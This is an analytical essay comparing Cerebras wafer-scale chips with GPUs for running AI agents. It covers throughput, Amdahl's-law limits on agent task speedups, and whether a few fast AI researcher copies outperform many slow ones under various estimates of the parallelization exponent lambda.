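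| | Wafers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 750 MW | 25,000 | 2.4–3.9 million |
| Speed of each copy | 750 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| Total tokens per second | 19 million | 120–195 million |

For the same power, the GPUs run about 100 to 160 times as many agents, each at a fifteenth of the speed, and generate six to ten times as many tokens in total. Neither column includes processing prompts.

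Xie and colleagues found that GB300 racks have 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second and 100 times at 120 tokens per second, so a data centre full of H100s would run far fewer agents than one full of GB300s on the same power.

Even 750 megawatts of wafers would be a small part of the world's capacity to generate text. At Kimi K2.6's measured speed of 981 tokens per second, 25,000 streams would produce about 25 million tokens per second. That is between 0.1 and 5 percent of what Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce running the same model.

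### What limits growth

Wafer supply is probably not the tightest limit. Over three years, 25,000 wafers is about 700 a month. At about $20,000 each, they would cost $500 million, or 2 percent of the original backlog. Cerebras says it has secured the supply it needs from TSMC. Its wafers use an older process than the newest GPUs and don't need HBM or the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a processor. The newer process, HBM and advanced packaging are all in short supply.

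Turning the wafers into computers is harder. Xie and colleagues write that by 2028 Cerebras will have to ship ten times as many systems as it has built since its founding. The company has added production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, and expects its manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold in 2026. Each CS-3 also needs 84 custom power converters from the American company Vicor, and ordinary server parts could not replace them. Systems built from 25,000 wafers would need 2.1 million of these converters.

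Cooling restricts where the machines can go. The chiller plant at Cerebras' Oklahoma site can remove about 21 megawatts of heat (6,000 tons of refrigeration), so cooling 750 megawatts would take about 36 such plants. The CS-3 also needs so much water flow that it requires larger pumps and pipes than most AI data centres have. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need about as much water per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks, so it could use standard equipment.

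Finding enough data-centre space may be the hardest part, and Xie and colleagues call it the major risk to the OpenAI contract. In August, Cerebras had 600 megawatts running or under contract, less than the 750 needed for OpenAI alone, and Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed deals. At the end of March, Cerebras had signed $2.3 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, and it signed another $1.6 billion in the second quarter. It is renting capacity from other companies until its own sites are ready, and MarketBeat (2026) reports that this will temporarily reduce its profit margin on cloud services.

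Cerebras also has to pay for the machines before OpenAI's payments arrive. At $450,000 each, 25,000 CS-3s would cost about $11 billion to build, but the company had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Wheatley reports that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts in November that the company was looking at ways to raise more money to meet demand.

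## From tokens per second to finished tasks

Generating tokens 14 times as fast speeds up an agent's whole task by less than 14 times. The agent also waits for programs to run, web pages to load and requests to cross the network, and a faster chip does not shorten those waits.

### The agent loop

An agent alternates between a model and its tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The software that connects the two, known as a harness, repeats four steps:

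1. It sends the model the context, and the model reads whatever is new.
2. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, a short instruction such as a command to run.
3. The harness runs the tool while the model waits.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and starts again.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, a developer's request took 4.3 minutes, with 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. In the median pass through the loop, the model had about 119,000 tokens of context in its cache, read 875 new ones and wrote only 214. Writing 214 tokens takes about four seconds at 50 tokens per second and 0.3 seconds at 750.

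OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) estimates the duration of a coding task by adding up four parts:

task time = output tokens ÷ generation speed + prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network overhead

Faster decoding shrinks only the first part.

### Amdahl's law and the GDPval test

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster memory can speed up a stream, also limits how much a faster stream can speed up a whole task:

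speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the agent spends generating tokens, and s is the factor by which generation speeds up. The rest of the time, 1 − f, stays the same.

Cerebras has published one test that fits this formula well. According to Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, the company ran GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, on July 31, 2026. It used GPT-5.6 Sol both times, once on OpenAI's standard service and once on Ultrafast, with Codex as the harness and reasoning set to medium. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality, although its tokens come up to 14 times faster. If the run reached the full factor of 14, the formula gives the share of time spent generating:

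f = (1 − 1 ÷ 5.6) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.88

A task that took 60 minutes on the standard service would have spent 53 minutes on generation and 7 on everything else. Ultrafast cuts generation to about 4 minutes, so the task takes about 11. The other work's share of the total time rises from 12 percent to almost two thirds. Doubling the token speed again would raise the overall speedup only from 5.6 times to 6.8, and even instant generation could not raise it above 8.7.

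The value of 0.88 depends on the factor of 14, which OpenAI gives as a maximum. With the factor of 11 implied by Artificial Analysis's measurement of the standard service, f would be 0.90. It cannot have been below 0.82, because then even instant generation would not have made the run 5.6 times faster.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Cerebras' other test compared different models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long. Er reports that the two were similarly accurate and that Ultrafast generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5.

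This comparison is weaker evidence about the hardware. If both models spent all their time writing, the gap between 11 and 7 would mean Sol wrote about 57 percent more text. If they wrote equal amounts, it would mean Fable spent about 94 percent of its time writing and the rest on work that Ultrafast did not speed up. The two totals are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

The amount of text can differ greatly between models, as it does between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The harnesses also differed. Sol ran in Codex on July 10, and Fable ran in Claude Code from July 13 to 15. Both models used a reasoning setting named "xhigh", but that setting may not represent the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

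Response times can overstate how much faster an agent will finish a task. VentureBeat reports that Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras answered a coding request with 10,000 input tokens in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service. This 29-fold difference covers a single response and includes no time for running tools. An agent would make many such requests and wait for a tool after most of them.

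### When half the time goes elsewhere

On the GDPval tasks, the agent apparently had little to wait for. If generation takes only half the time, the same 14-fold gain has a much smaller effect:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 14) ≈ 1.9

An hour-long task would have 30 minutes of generation, which shrinks to about 2, and 30 minutes of other work, which doesn't shrink, for a total of 32 minutes. A stream 28 times as fast would save only one minute more. Halving the other work would save 15 minutes and bring the task down to 17.

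For such tasks, GPUs can do almost as well as wafers. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced on October 1 that OpenAI's newer model has an Ultrafast mode on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as standard mode. With f at 0.88, an 8-fold gain in token speed makes a task 4.4 times as fast, compared with 5.6 times for a 14-fold gain. With f at 0.5, the speedups are 1.8 and 1.9, and few users would notice the difference.

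### How agents' time divides

Researchers who have timed agents report very different values of f. Most measure the model's share of the time, which also includes prefill and sometimes queueing, so their figures are upper limits for f.

The model's share of the time is highest when the tools are quick. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The models took 71 to 98 percent of the time, with the lowest share on GAIA, whose questions often require web searches. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports 60 to 72 percent for agents that search the web and 99.87 percent for short programming problems, where the only tool use is a quick run of the finished code.

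Real software projects have slower tools. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, generation took 41 percent of the total response time and tools took nearly 60 percent. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4 percent of tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. The median request had 28.8 seconds of generation and only 0.3 seconds of tool time, so faster generation would shorten most requests by a much larger percentage than it would shorten the total response time.

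Agents also need time to start. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 software engineering tasks, each in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs). Preparing the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the time, the model took 40 to 45 percent, and tools took 13 to 24 percent.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten kinds of agents. In five of them, tools and other work outside the model took at least as much time as the model. An agent that controlled a desktop spent over 70 percent of its time on the desktop software, and an automated machine-learning researcher spent 90 percent of its time running experiments, which can take hours.

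The desktop result contrasts with *OSWorld-Human* (2025), which found that model calls for planning and reflection took 76 to 96 percent of an older desktop agent's time, also on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. That agent called large models for both, often with thousands of tokens of context, which probably explains much of the difference. The value of f therefore depends on the task, the agent's design and how fast its model already runs.

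The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares. It assumes that everything inside the model's share becomes 14 times as fast.

| Work | Model's share of the time | Speedup of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Automated machine-learning research | at most 10% | at most 1.1 |
| Controlling a desktop, 2026 agent | under 30% | under 1.4 |
| Developers' daily requests | 41% | 1.6 |
| Software tasks in fresh containers | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 |
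| Web search | 60–72% | 2.3–3.0 |
| Claude Code on five benchmarks | 71–98% | 2.9–11 |
| GDPval, inferred from Cerebras' test | 88% | 5.6 |
| Short programming problems | 99.87% | 13.8 |

Some of these speedups may be underestimates. A tool call can start another agent, and both Zhu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues count that subagent's work as tool time, although much of it is generation that a faster chip would also speed up. In Yuan and colleagues' GAIA runs, calls to subagents averaged five to fifteen minutes for three of the four model settings.

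The table also leaves out the time developers spend reading, thinking or doing something else while a session is open. Even with each of these gaps capped at one hour, they make up 64 percent of session time in the TraceLab data, while tools take 21 percent and generation takes 14.5 percent. Generating tokens 14 times as fast would then make the sessions only 1.16 times as fast.

Faster answers might also shorten the human gaps. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that tasks now finish before he has time to switch to other work. OpenAI reported in October that Ultrafast had cut its engineers' incident investigations from hours to minutes. These accounts come from the companies that sell the service and lack a controlled comparison, but they describe a benefit that is left out when Amdahl's law is applied with human time held fixed.

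### The wait before the first token

Every model call has a delay before the first token arrives. The request crosses the network, the provider checks it, it may wait in a queue, and the model reads the new input. Agents write so little per call that these delays can add up to as much time as the writing itself.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took 3.1 seconds per call to produce its first token. It then wrote at a median of 61 tokens per second, so a median output of 184 tokens took 3.0 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, the writing would take a quarter of a second, but the call would only shorten from 6.1 seconds to 3.3. Combining medians is rough, but it suggests that f was close to 0.5 for a typical Codex call, even before counting tools.

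Prefill need not cause much of this delay. When the cache held the earlier context, decoding took 91.0 to 98.6 percent of the model's time on Yuan and colleagues' own server, and prefill took the rest. A commercial service also has queues and other processing. *JS$^2$* finds that queueing overtakes decoding as the main delay when many agents share a server.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it prepared Codex-Spark for Cerebras' wafers. Requests and answers pass through the company's API, which adds some delay. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) explains that earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens per second, slow enough to hide that delay. At 1,000 tokens per second, users were waiting for the API's ordinary processors before they could use the fast chips.

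Suppose an agent writes 13,000 tokens over 30 calls, and each call has one second of overhead. Ignoring tools, the total time is:

at 65 tokens per second: 200 + 30 = 230 seconds

at 1,000 tokens per second: 13 + 30 = 43 seconds

Generating tokens 15 times as fast makes the agent only 5.3 times as fast overall. Also cutting the overhead by 80 percent would reduce the total time to 19 seconds, making the agent 12 times as fast as it was originally.

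OpenAI reports that it cut the overhead per round trip by 80 percent. Its engineers began by storing reusable data in memory, removing detours through other internal services and speeding up some safety checks. These changes improved the time to the first token by about 45 percent, but that was not enough. The API still treated every call as a new request and processed the whole conversation again, so the overhead grew as the agent worked.

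The solution was to keep one connection open for the whole task. The server keeps the conversation in memory, the harness sends only what is new, and some safety checks examine only the new part. Work such as billing can continue while the next call runs.

Yu and Nathan report that this made agents up to 40 percent faster from start to finish. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* gives the same figure for tasks with at least 20 tool calls. InfoQ reports that the developers of Cline, another coding agent, tested the connection with GPT-5.2-Codex and found gains of about 15 percent on simple tasks and 39 percent on complex ones. Complex tasks probably gain more because they involve more calls and longer conversations.

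### Faster tools

Running tests is the main job to speed up in software work. In Zheng and colleagues' study, tests took 73 percent of command-line time with one model and 45 percent with the other. An operator could spread tests over more processor cores or run only the tests that a change affects. Codex-Spark saves time by not running tests unless the user asks, which is riskier.

Keeping containers ready would help even more. Without the start-up time, the model's share of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tasks rises to between 65 and 80 percent. A 14-fold gain in token speed would then make the remaining work 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast, instead of 1.6 to 1.7 times.

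Part of the tool time isn't spent running tools. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the time from each call to its result with the time the tool ran. The difference was 78 of 418 hours, or 19 percent. They suspect that much of the longest waiting comes from commands that need approval from a person or an automatic check.

Agents also repeat one another's searches. Chang and colleagues examined about 374,000 queries from a commercial search agent and found that 27 percent of the distinct queries occurred more than once and accounted for 67 percent of all calls. In their test, caching results eliminated 35 percent of redundant calls and cut total search time by 19 percent.

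### Keeping the context in the cache

The system has to keep the KV cache while a tool runs, or the model must process the whole conversation again. At the prefill speed in the earlier Llama example, processing 119,000 tokens would take at least 4.3 seconds. A stream at 750 tokens per second writes a typical 214-token output in 0.3 seconds, so losing the cache once would add as much time as writing 15 such outputs.

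In the TraceLab data, about 96 percent of input tokens came from the cache. Even so, for every token of new input, the models had to reprocess 3.8 tokens that had been lost from the cache. Most of these losses happened while a person was reading or typing, because providers delete idle caches after a while.

A server with too many agents loses caches while they are still in use. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents on one server from 15 to 20, the share of input tokens found in the cache fell from 99 to 17 percent, and prefill time per call rose from 0.5 to 2.2 seconds. Decoding slowed from 30 to 17 tokens per second for each agent because the extra prefill competed with it for the GPUs. Fast chips could lose much of their speed in the same way if an operator runs too many agents on them.

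### Running calls in parallel and starting them early

If a model asks for several independent searches in one response, the harness can run them at the same time. *TomasuLLM* (2026) gives the resulting time as a sum over all passes through the loop:

loop time = sum of (model time + time of the slowest tool call in that pass)

Three searches of 2, 3 and 4 seconds would take 9 seconds one after another but only 4 in parallel. Agents rarely run tool calls in parallel, though. The agents in the TraceLab data made an average of only 1.2 tool calls per model call. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 to 25 percent of calls on two benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them, because most calls depend on an earlier result.

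A harness can also predict the next tool call and start it while the model is still reasoning. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a small, fast model makes the prediction. Bai and colleagues use the main model instead. Just after the main model starts writing, their system creates a second stream from the same cache and forces it to write a tool call immediately. If confidence in the predicted call is high enough, the system starts the tool. It uses the result only if the main stream later makes exactly the same call.

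The main model predicted which tool it would use with 98 percent accuracy on GAIA, but its early predictions rarely matched the entire call. The match rate was 8 percent at the start of its reasoning and 61 percent after 80 percent of the reasoning. On GAIA, the system cut the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th-percentile time from 132 to 108 seconds.

The possible gain depends on how much of an agent's running time is spent waiting for tools. Bai and colleagues measured shares of 16 to 37 percent, and at the upper end, perfect guessing would make an agent 1.58 times as fast. *ETA* (2026) reports a share of only 4.1 percent for a reasoning model on a customer-service benchmark, which limits the speedup to 1.043 times. *ETA* therefore uses the early call to shorten the reasoning instead. When the result is ready and the choice of action seems settled, the system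 ends the reasoning and has the model write its action.

Fast chips make early calls less useful, because the harness has less generation time in which to hide the wait. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the guess came 2,000 tokens before the real call. At 50 tokens per second, that leaves 40 seconds for the tool to run, but at 750 it leaves 2.7. With perfect overlap, a task takes as long as the longer of its two parts:

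task time = max(generation time, tool time)

For the hour-long task with 30 minutes of each, perfect overlap would save 30 minutes on the slow stream but only 2 minutes on the fast stream, because only 2 minutes of generation remain there.

To save more, a harness would have to run several future calls at once. *TomasuLLM* does this by predicting calls from later passes through the loop and hiding their effects until the agent makes them. Wrong guesses waste work. The harness can discard the result of an unnecessary search, but some calls, such as sending an email, are too risky to run on a guess because they can't be undone.

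## A few fast researchers or many slow ones

With 750 megawatts of power, OpenAI could run about 25,000 agents at 750 tokens per second on Cerebras wafers, or 2.4 to 3.9 million agents at 50 tokens per second on GPUs. The GPUs would produce six to ten times as much text in total. A lab that wants AI to do its research should therefore choose the wafers only if one fast researcher is worth more than a hundred slow ones, which could be the case because research is hard to split among many agents.

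### Why research is hard to divide

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that research has no such guarantee, because two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine their results.

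Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes two obstacles in AI research. One is serial depth, which means that many steps in a chain of computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips can run more chains side by side, but finishing a chain sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. The other obstacle is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

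Suppose a project takes a total of 10 billion tokens of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps is 10 million tokens. A thousand agents at 50 tokens per second could finish it in 56 hours. Ten thousand agents at the same speed would also need 56 hours, because the chain alone takes that long. A hundred agents at 700 tokens per second would finish in 40 hours, although together they generate about a seventh as many tokens per second as the ten thousand.

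Now suppose the project takes 100 billion tokens, with the same longest chain. The ten thousand slow agents still finish in 56 hours, but the hundred fast ones need more than two weeks. Which group finishes first depends on the length of the chain relative to the total amount of work, and for most research nobody knows either number in advance.

### The break-even price of speed

Forecasters usually summarize all this in a single exponent:

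research labour = s × N^λ

Here N is the number of copies and s is their speed relative to a slow copy. The exponent λ (lambda), normally between 0 and 1, describes how well the work divides. Doubling the labour takes twice as many copies if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. Doubling the speed always doubles the labour, because each copy works twice as fast. Forecasters call the diminishing returns from adding copies a parallelization penalty.

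Suppose a budget pays for N slow copies, and a fast copy needs c times as much hardware. The same budget then pays for N ÷ c fast copies, and speed wins if:

s × (N ÷ c)^λ > N^λ

N cancels out, which leaves:

c < s^(1/λ)

The answer is therefore the same for small and large laboratories. The table gives the highest price worth paying for two speedups. The first is OpenAI's maximum figure for how much faster GPT-5.6 Sol writes on wafers. The second is the model's speedup on the office tasks in Cerebras' GDPval test, where part of the time went to work other than writing.

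| Speedup | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 196 | 81 | 43 |
| 5.6 | 31 | 18 | 12 |

One copy of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers uses as much power as roughly 100 to 160 copies on GPUs. Of the cases in the table, using the single faster copy is worthwhile only when the work speeds up 14-fold and λ is 0.5.

On GDPval, a fast agent in the 5.6-fold case writes for about 4 of every 11 minutes and waits for the rest. If the system moves the agent's cache to slower memory during the waits, one fast stream can serve nearly three agents, while a slow stream can serve only slightly more than one. The price of a fast agent then falls by a factor of 2.5, to that of 40 to 64 slow copies, which is still above the break-even price of 31.

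Rearranging the formula gives the value of λ below which speed wins:

λ < ln(s) ÷ ln(c)

| Fast option, compared with slow GPU copies | Speedup | Slow copies given up per fast copy | Speed wins if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers, writing only | 14 | 100–160 | 0.52–0.57 |
| The same, on GDPval tasks with shared streams | 5.6 | 40–64 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Trillion-parameter model, 54 copies on 20 wafers | 20 | 50–60 | 0.73–0.77 |
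| Trillion-parameter model, one copy per wafer | 20 | 130–170 | 0.58–0.62 |
| GPUs set up for speed, in one InferenceX test | 10 | 300 | 0.40 |

The third row is the most favourable to wafers, but it relies on the optimistic count of 54 streams. The last row is the least favourable. In that test, each GPU's throughput fell by a factor of 30 and each copy used ten times as many tokens per second, so the number of copies fell by a factor of 300. A large speedup costs less on wafers than on this GPU setup.

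Most of these thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Unfortunately, so do most estimates of λ.

### How little is known about λ

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study of what might happen after AI takes over AI research, uses 0.6. An earlier model by Tom Davidson, a co-author of the study, used 0.7. Davidson has since lowered his median estimate to 0.4 and acknowledges that there is very little evidence for what the number should be.

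One way to test a value of λ is to check whether its implications are plausible. If λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers accomplish as much as the original group working 2.5 times as fast, which seems plausible for a large laboratory. But a thousand average researchers would then accomplish only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. That is hard to believe, so a single exponent probably cannot describe both a small team and a huge one.

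Historical data do not settle the question. They show how fast a technology improved while the number of researchers grew, which depends on two things at once: how well researchers work in parallel, and how much harder new ideas become to find. In Forethought's model, the number that history can reveal is:

returns to research = λ × α ÷ β

The exponent α measures how much progress depends on researchers' labour rather than on computing power for experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which make λα/β equal to 1.2. With the same α, a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.125 also give 1.2, as do a λ of 0.9 and a β of 0.375. The same history therefore doesn't show whether faster researchers are worth having fewer of them.

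Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Running the same test with a few fast agents would directly measure the tradeoff between the speed and number of agents.

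Experiments also need computing power, which may limit fast and slow researchers alike. Forethought's formula accounts for this by raising the research labour of both groups to the same power α, which shrinks the difference between them but does not change which group makes faster progress. With α at 0.5, a fourfold advantage in research labour makes progress only twice as fast.

### What forecasts assume about copies and speed

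Forethought considers an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In its simple economic model, the larger number of researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and their higher speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they make it 15 times as fast, though Forethought settles on a more cautious median of 8 after comparing several methods.

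The study also sketches where such a process could lead, from 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. The number of copies would grow a thousandfold and speed only fourfold. Even with the penalty at λ = 0.6, the extra copies would contribute more than the extra speed, because they would multiply research labour by 63.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It works through the tradeoff for a hypothetical chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The chip runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

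To run the most copies, Dean puts one model instance on each chip and fills the remaining memory with caches for 440 streams. Each pass reads 16 terabytes, so each stream gets 45 tokens per second, and a thousand chips run 440,000 copies. To maximize speed, Dean spreads each instance over ten chips and gives it only ten streams. The same thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

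That is a 30-fold speedup with 440 times fewer copies, which increases research labour only if λ is below 0.56. Dean's forecast for early 2027 falls between these two extremes, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on about 4,000 of these chips. The table compares all three settings on the same number of chips, with the research labour of the slow setting as 1.

| Setting | Copies | Tokens per second each | Research labour at λ = 0.5 | Research labour at λ = 0.7 |
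|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 1,760,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 300,000 | 230 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Highest speed | 4,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The compromise is better than both extremes at either value of λ. Dean's numbers imply that it puts each instance on about four chips with 300 streams. This makes each copy five times as fast while total throughput falls by only 13 percent, because the batches are still large enough to spread each read of the weights over many streams. The last sixfold increase in speed reduces throughput far more. A laboratory should probably start with the fivefold speedup, whatever it believes about λ.

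The compromise is also easier to build because it gives the chips more time to exchange results, which the calculation assumes happens without delay. If the chips running Dean's 250-layer model had to combine results three times per layer, as in Nvidia's study of the limits, they would have less than a microsecond for each exchange at 1,350 tokens per second, even if reading the weights took no time. At 230 tokens per second, they would have almost 6 microseconds.

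Dean's detailed table forecasts 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second at the end of 2027. The summary forecasts more, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers already passed 430 tokens per second in August 2026, but Cerebras' whole cloud could then run only perhaps 2,000 such agents. The forecast was too low for the speed of the fastest services, but so far those services can run far fewer copies than it predicted.

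Dean describes the even split between the number of copies and their speed as naive speculation. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, as each additional copy adds less.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project after its AI 2027 forecast, moved the group's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. In this model, extra coding labour has diminishing returns because projects run short of computing power for experiments. The fastest progress comes mainly from better "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

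A fast agent can consider more alternatives before it chooses an experiment, and many slow agents can each propose one. Neither approach guarantees better choices. Which one works better is an open question, and the answer can't be determined from λ.

### Tokens and human thinking speed

Forecasts like these often give an AI's speed as a multiple of human speed, but that multiple depends heavily on what the human is doing. Dean's figure of 50 times human speed corresponds to 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks 10 words per second. People read about four words per second, and a quick typist writes about one. The table uses an assumed ratio of three quarters of a word per token.

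| Human activity | AI at 50 tokens/s | AI at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 1 word per second | 38 times as fast | 560 times |
| Reading, 4 words per second | 9 times | 140 times |
| Thinking, as Dean counts it, 10 words per second | 4 times | 56 times |

None of these baselines is clearly right. A mathematician may take a second to picture a surface or see that an approach will fail, while a model may write hundreds of tokens to do the same. A model can also work through much of a problem without writing anything down. And models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra differ in how much they write for the same task.

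A better measure is the time taken to finish the same task at the same quality. Extra time can sometimes make up for weaker ability. Around 1997, chess programs on home computers could play as well as the best human players, but only with far more time to think. Comparing moves examined per second would have made the programs look much faster than people, even though they were slower at equal strength.

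An AI can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person with a full-time job. It is not always clear whether forecasts of thinking speed include these extra hours.

The break-even formula avoids most of these problems, because s compares two speeds of the same model. If both copies write the same text to solve the same problem, it doesn't matter how many tokens equal one human thought.

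### The case for paying for speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that the tasks most limited by serial thought matter most during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI makes AI research at least ten times as fast as today. He relies on Steinhardt's rule that cutting utilization by some factor raises each stream's speed by the square of that factor. If models normally ran at five times human speed, they could run at 125 times human speed with a fifth of the throughput.

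In that example, each copy runs 25 times as fast, but there are only 1/125 as many. Research labour more than doubles if λ is 0.5 and falls by 15 percent if λ is 0.7. On the GPUs in the InferenceX test, a tenfold speedup would cut research labour by about 40 percent even with λ at 0.5. Kokotajlo's point about serial tasks does not depend on the rule, but the claim that very high speed takes little extra compute does. Wafer-scale chips make that claim more plausible again, at least for laboratories that can get them.

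Gwern argues that even if AI systems never become much more intelligent than people, they can become much faster, because no natural law limits a human-level AI to human speed. Speed can also partly replace intelligence. A crude robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to its opponent's move, and a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades.

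In these examples, one side wins by reacting first. A laboratory may race its rivals to a discovery, but over weeks or months, and the correct answer does not depend on how fast the researcher works. The argument therefore applies better to defending a computer network than to proving a theorem. Gwern also notes that a slightly smarter controller can make up for a large loss of speed.

Gwern also suggests that running ten fast copies of a model on the same problem and picking the best answer could match a much bigger model. The copies need to vary, because ten that make the same mistake are no better than one.

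### Throughput and memory as the better investment

Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that people should compare AIs with humans by total computation instead of serial speed. A GPU's clock ticks a billion times per second, but nothing useful happens in one tick. A matrix multiplication has to last about 100 microseconds to use an A100 efficiently, and a large model might need 200 of them in a row for each token. Each token would then take 20 milliseconds, so the model would produce 50 tokens per second, which Erdil considers not far from human reading speed.

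Erdil also cites an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. Models at the time used between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so that much computation could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concludes that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at doing many things in parallel.

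Hardware now exceeds 50 tokens per second, so that is no longer a practical limit. Erdil's reason for the limit still applies to GPUs, which cannot run much faster without wasting most of their arithmetic units. But throughput is the right measure of research only if λ is 1. Research labour is then s × N, which equals total tokens per second, and the GPUs provide six to ten times as much of it. If λ is lower, two systems with the same throughput can accomplish different amounts of research.

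Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that agents need memory more than speed when nobody is waiting for them. He calls coding a temporary use for fast chips, because today a person decides what to build, waits for the work and checks it. Once machines take over those steps, he expects the CPUs that run an agent's tools to matter more than fast GPUs. He also expects work without people to be the largest market by far, because the number of people no longer limits it.

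The case against paying for speed is convincing for unrelated jobs. A company with ten thousand separate contracts to review loses nothing by giving each one to a slow agent, so λ is close to 1. The point about memory also applies to research, because a researcher who has forgotten last week's failed experiments may waste more time than a fast chip saves.

A research programme may instead be a chain of discoveries that takes hundreds of overnight jobs, run one after another. Cutting each job from a night to an hour would shorten a year of work to a few weeks.

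Customers' purchases are weak evidence on whether to run a few fast researchers or many slow ones. AI companies now sell the same model in fast, priority, standard and batch versions, and Xie and colleagues conclude from the spending that buyers prefer fast tokens. But many of those buyers are programmers who wait for each answer, and Thompson expects that use to disappear. Other customers prefer the discount on batch versions.

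### How well AI copies work together

Most intuitions about λ come from human teams, and AI copies avoid some of the problems those teams have. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as the others, without years of education or weeks of training. Copies can share code and experiment logs in a form they can all read, and they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Forethought adds that they might one day exchange their internal numbers directly instead of writing to one another.

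Other drawbacks remain, and duplicated effort is worse than in human teams because copies of the same model tend to think alike. A hundred copies may all try the same idea first. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fine-tuning copies in different ways could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but Trammell thinks they are much less varied today.

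Agents also need time to keep up with each other's work. If 10,000 agents each write a 100-token note every hour and everyone reads everything, each agent has a million new tokens to read per hour, enough to fill the context window of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 agents, each would have only 10,000. A large group therefore needs managers, summaries or a shared database, any of which can lose important information. A smaller group of fast agents relies less on these.

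Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large but limited one-time improvement in parallel work. In Trammell's model, the available tools for dividing and combining work limit the amount of useful research effort. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are one such tool. Better tools raise this limit, but developing them is itself research and takes time.

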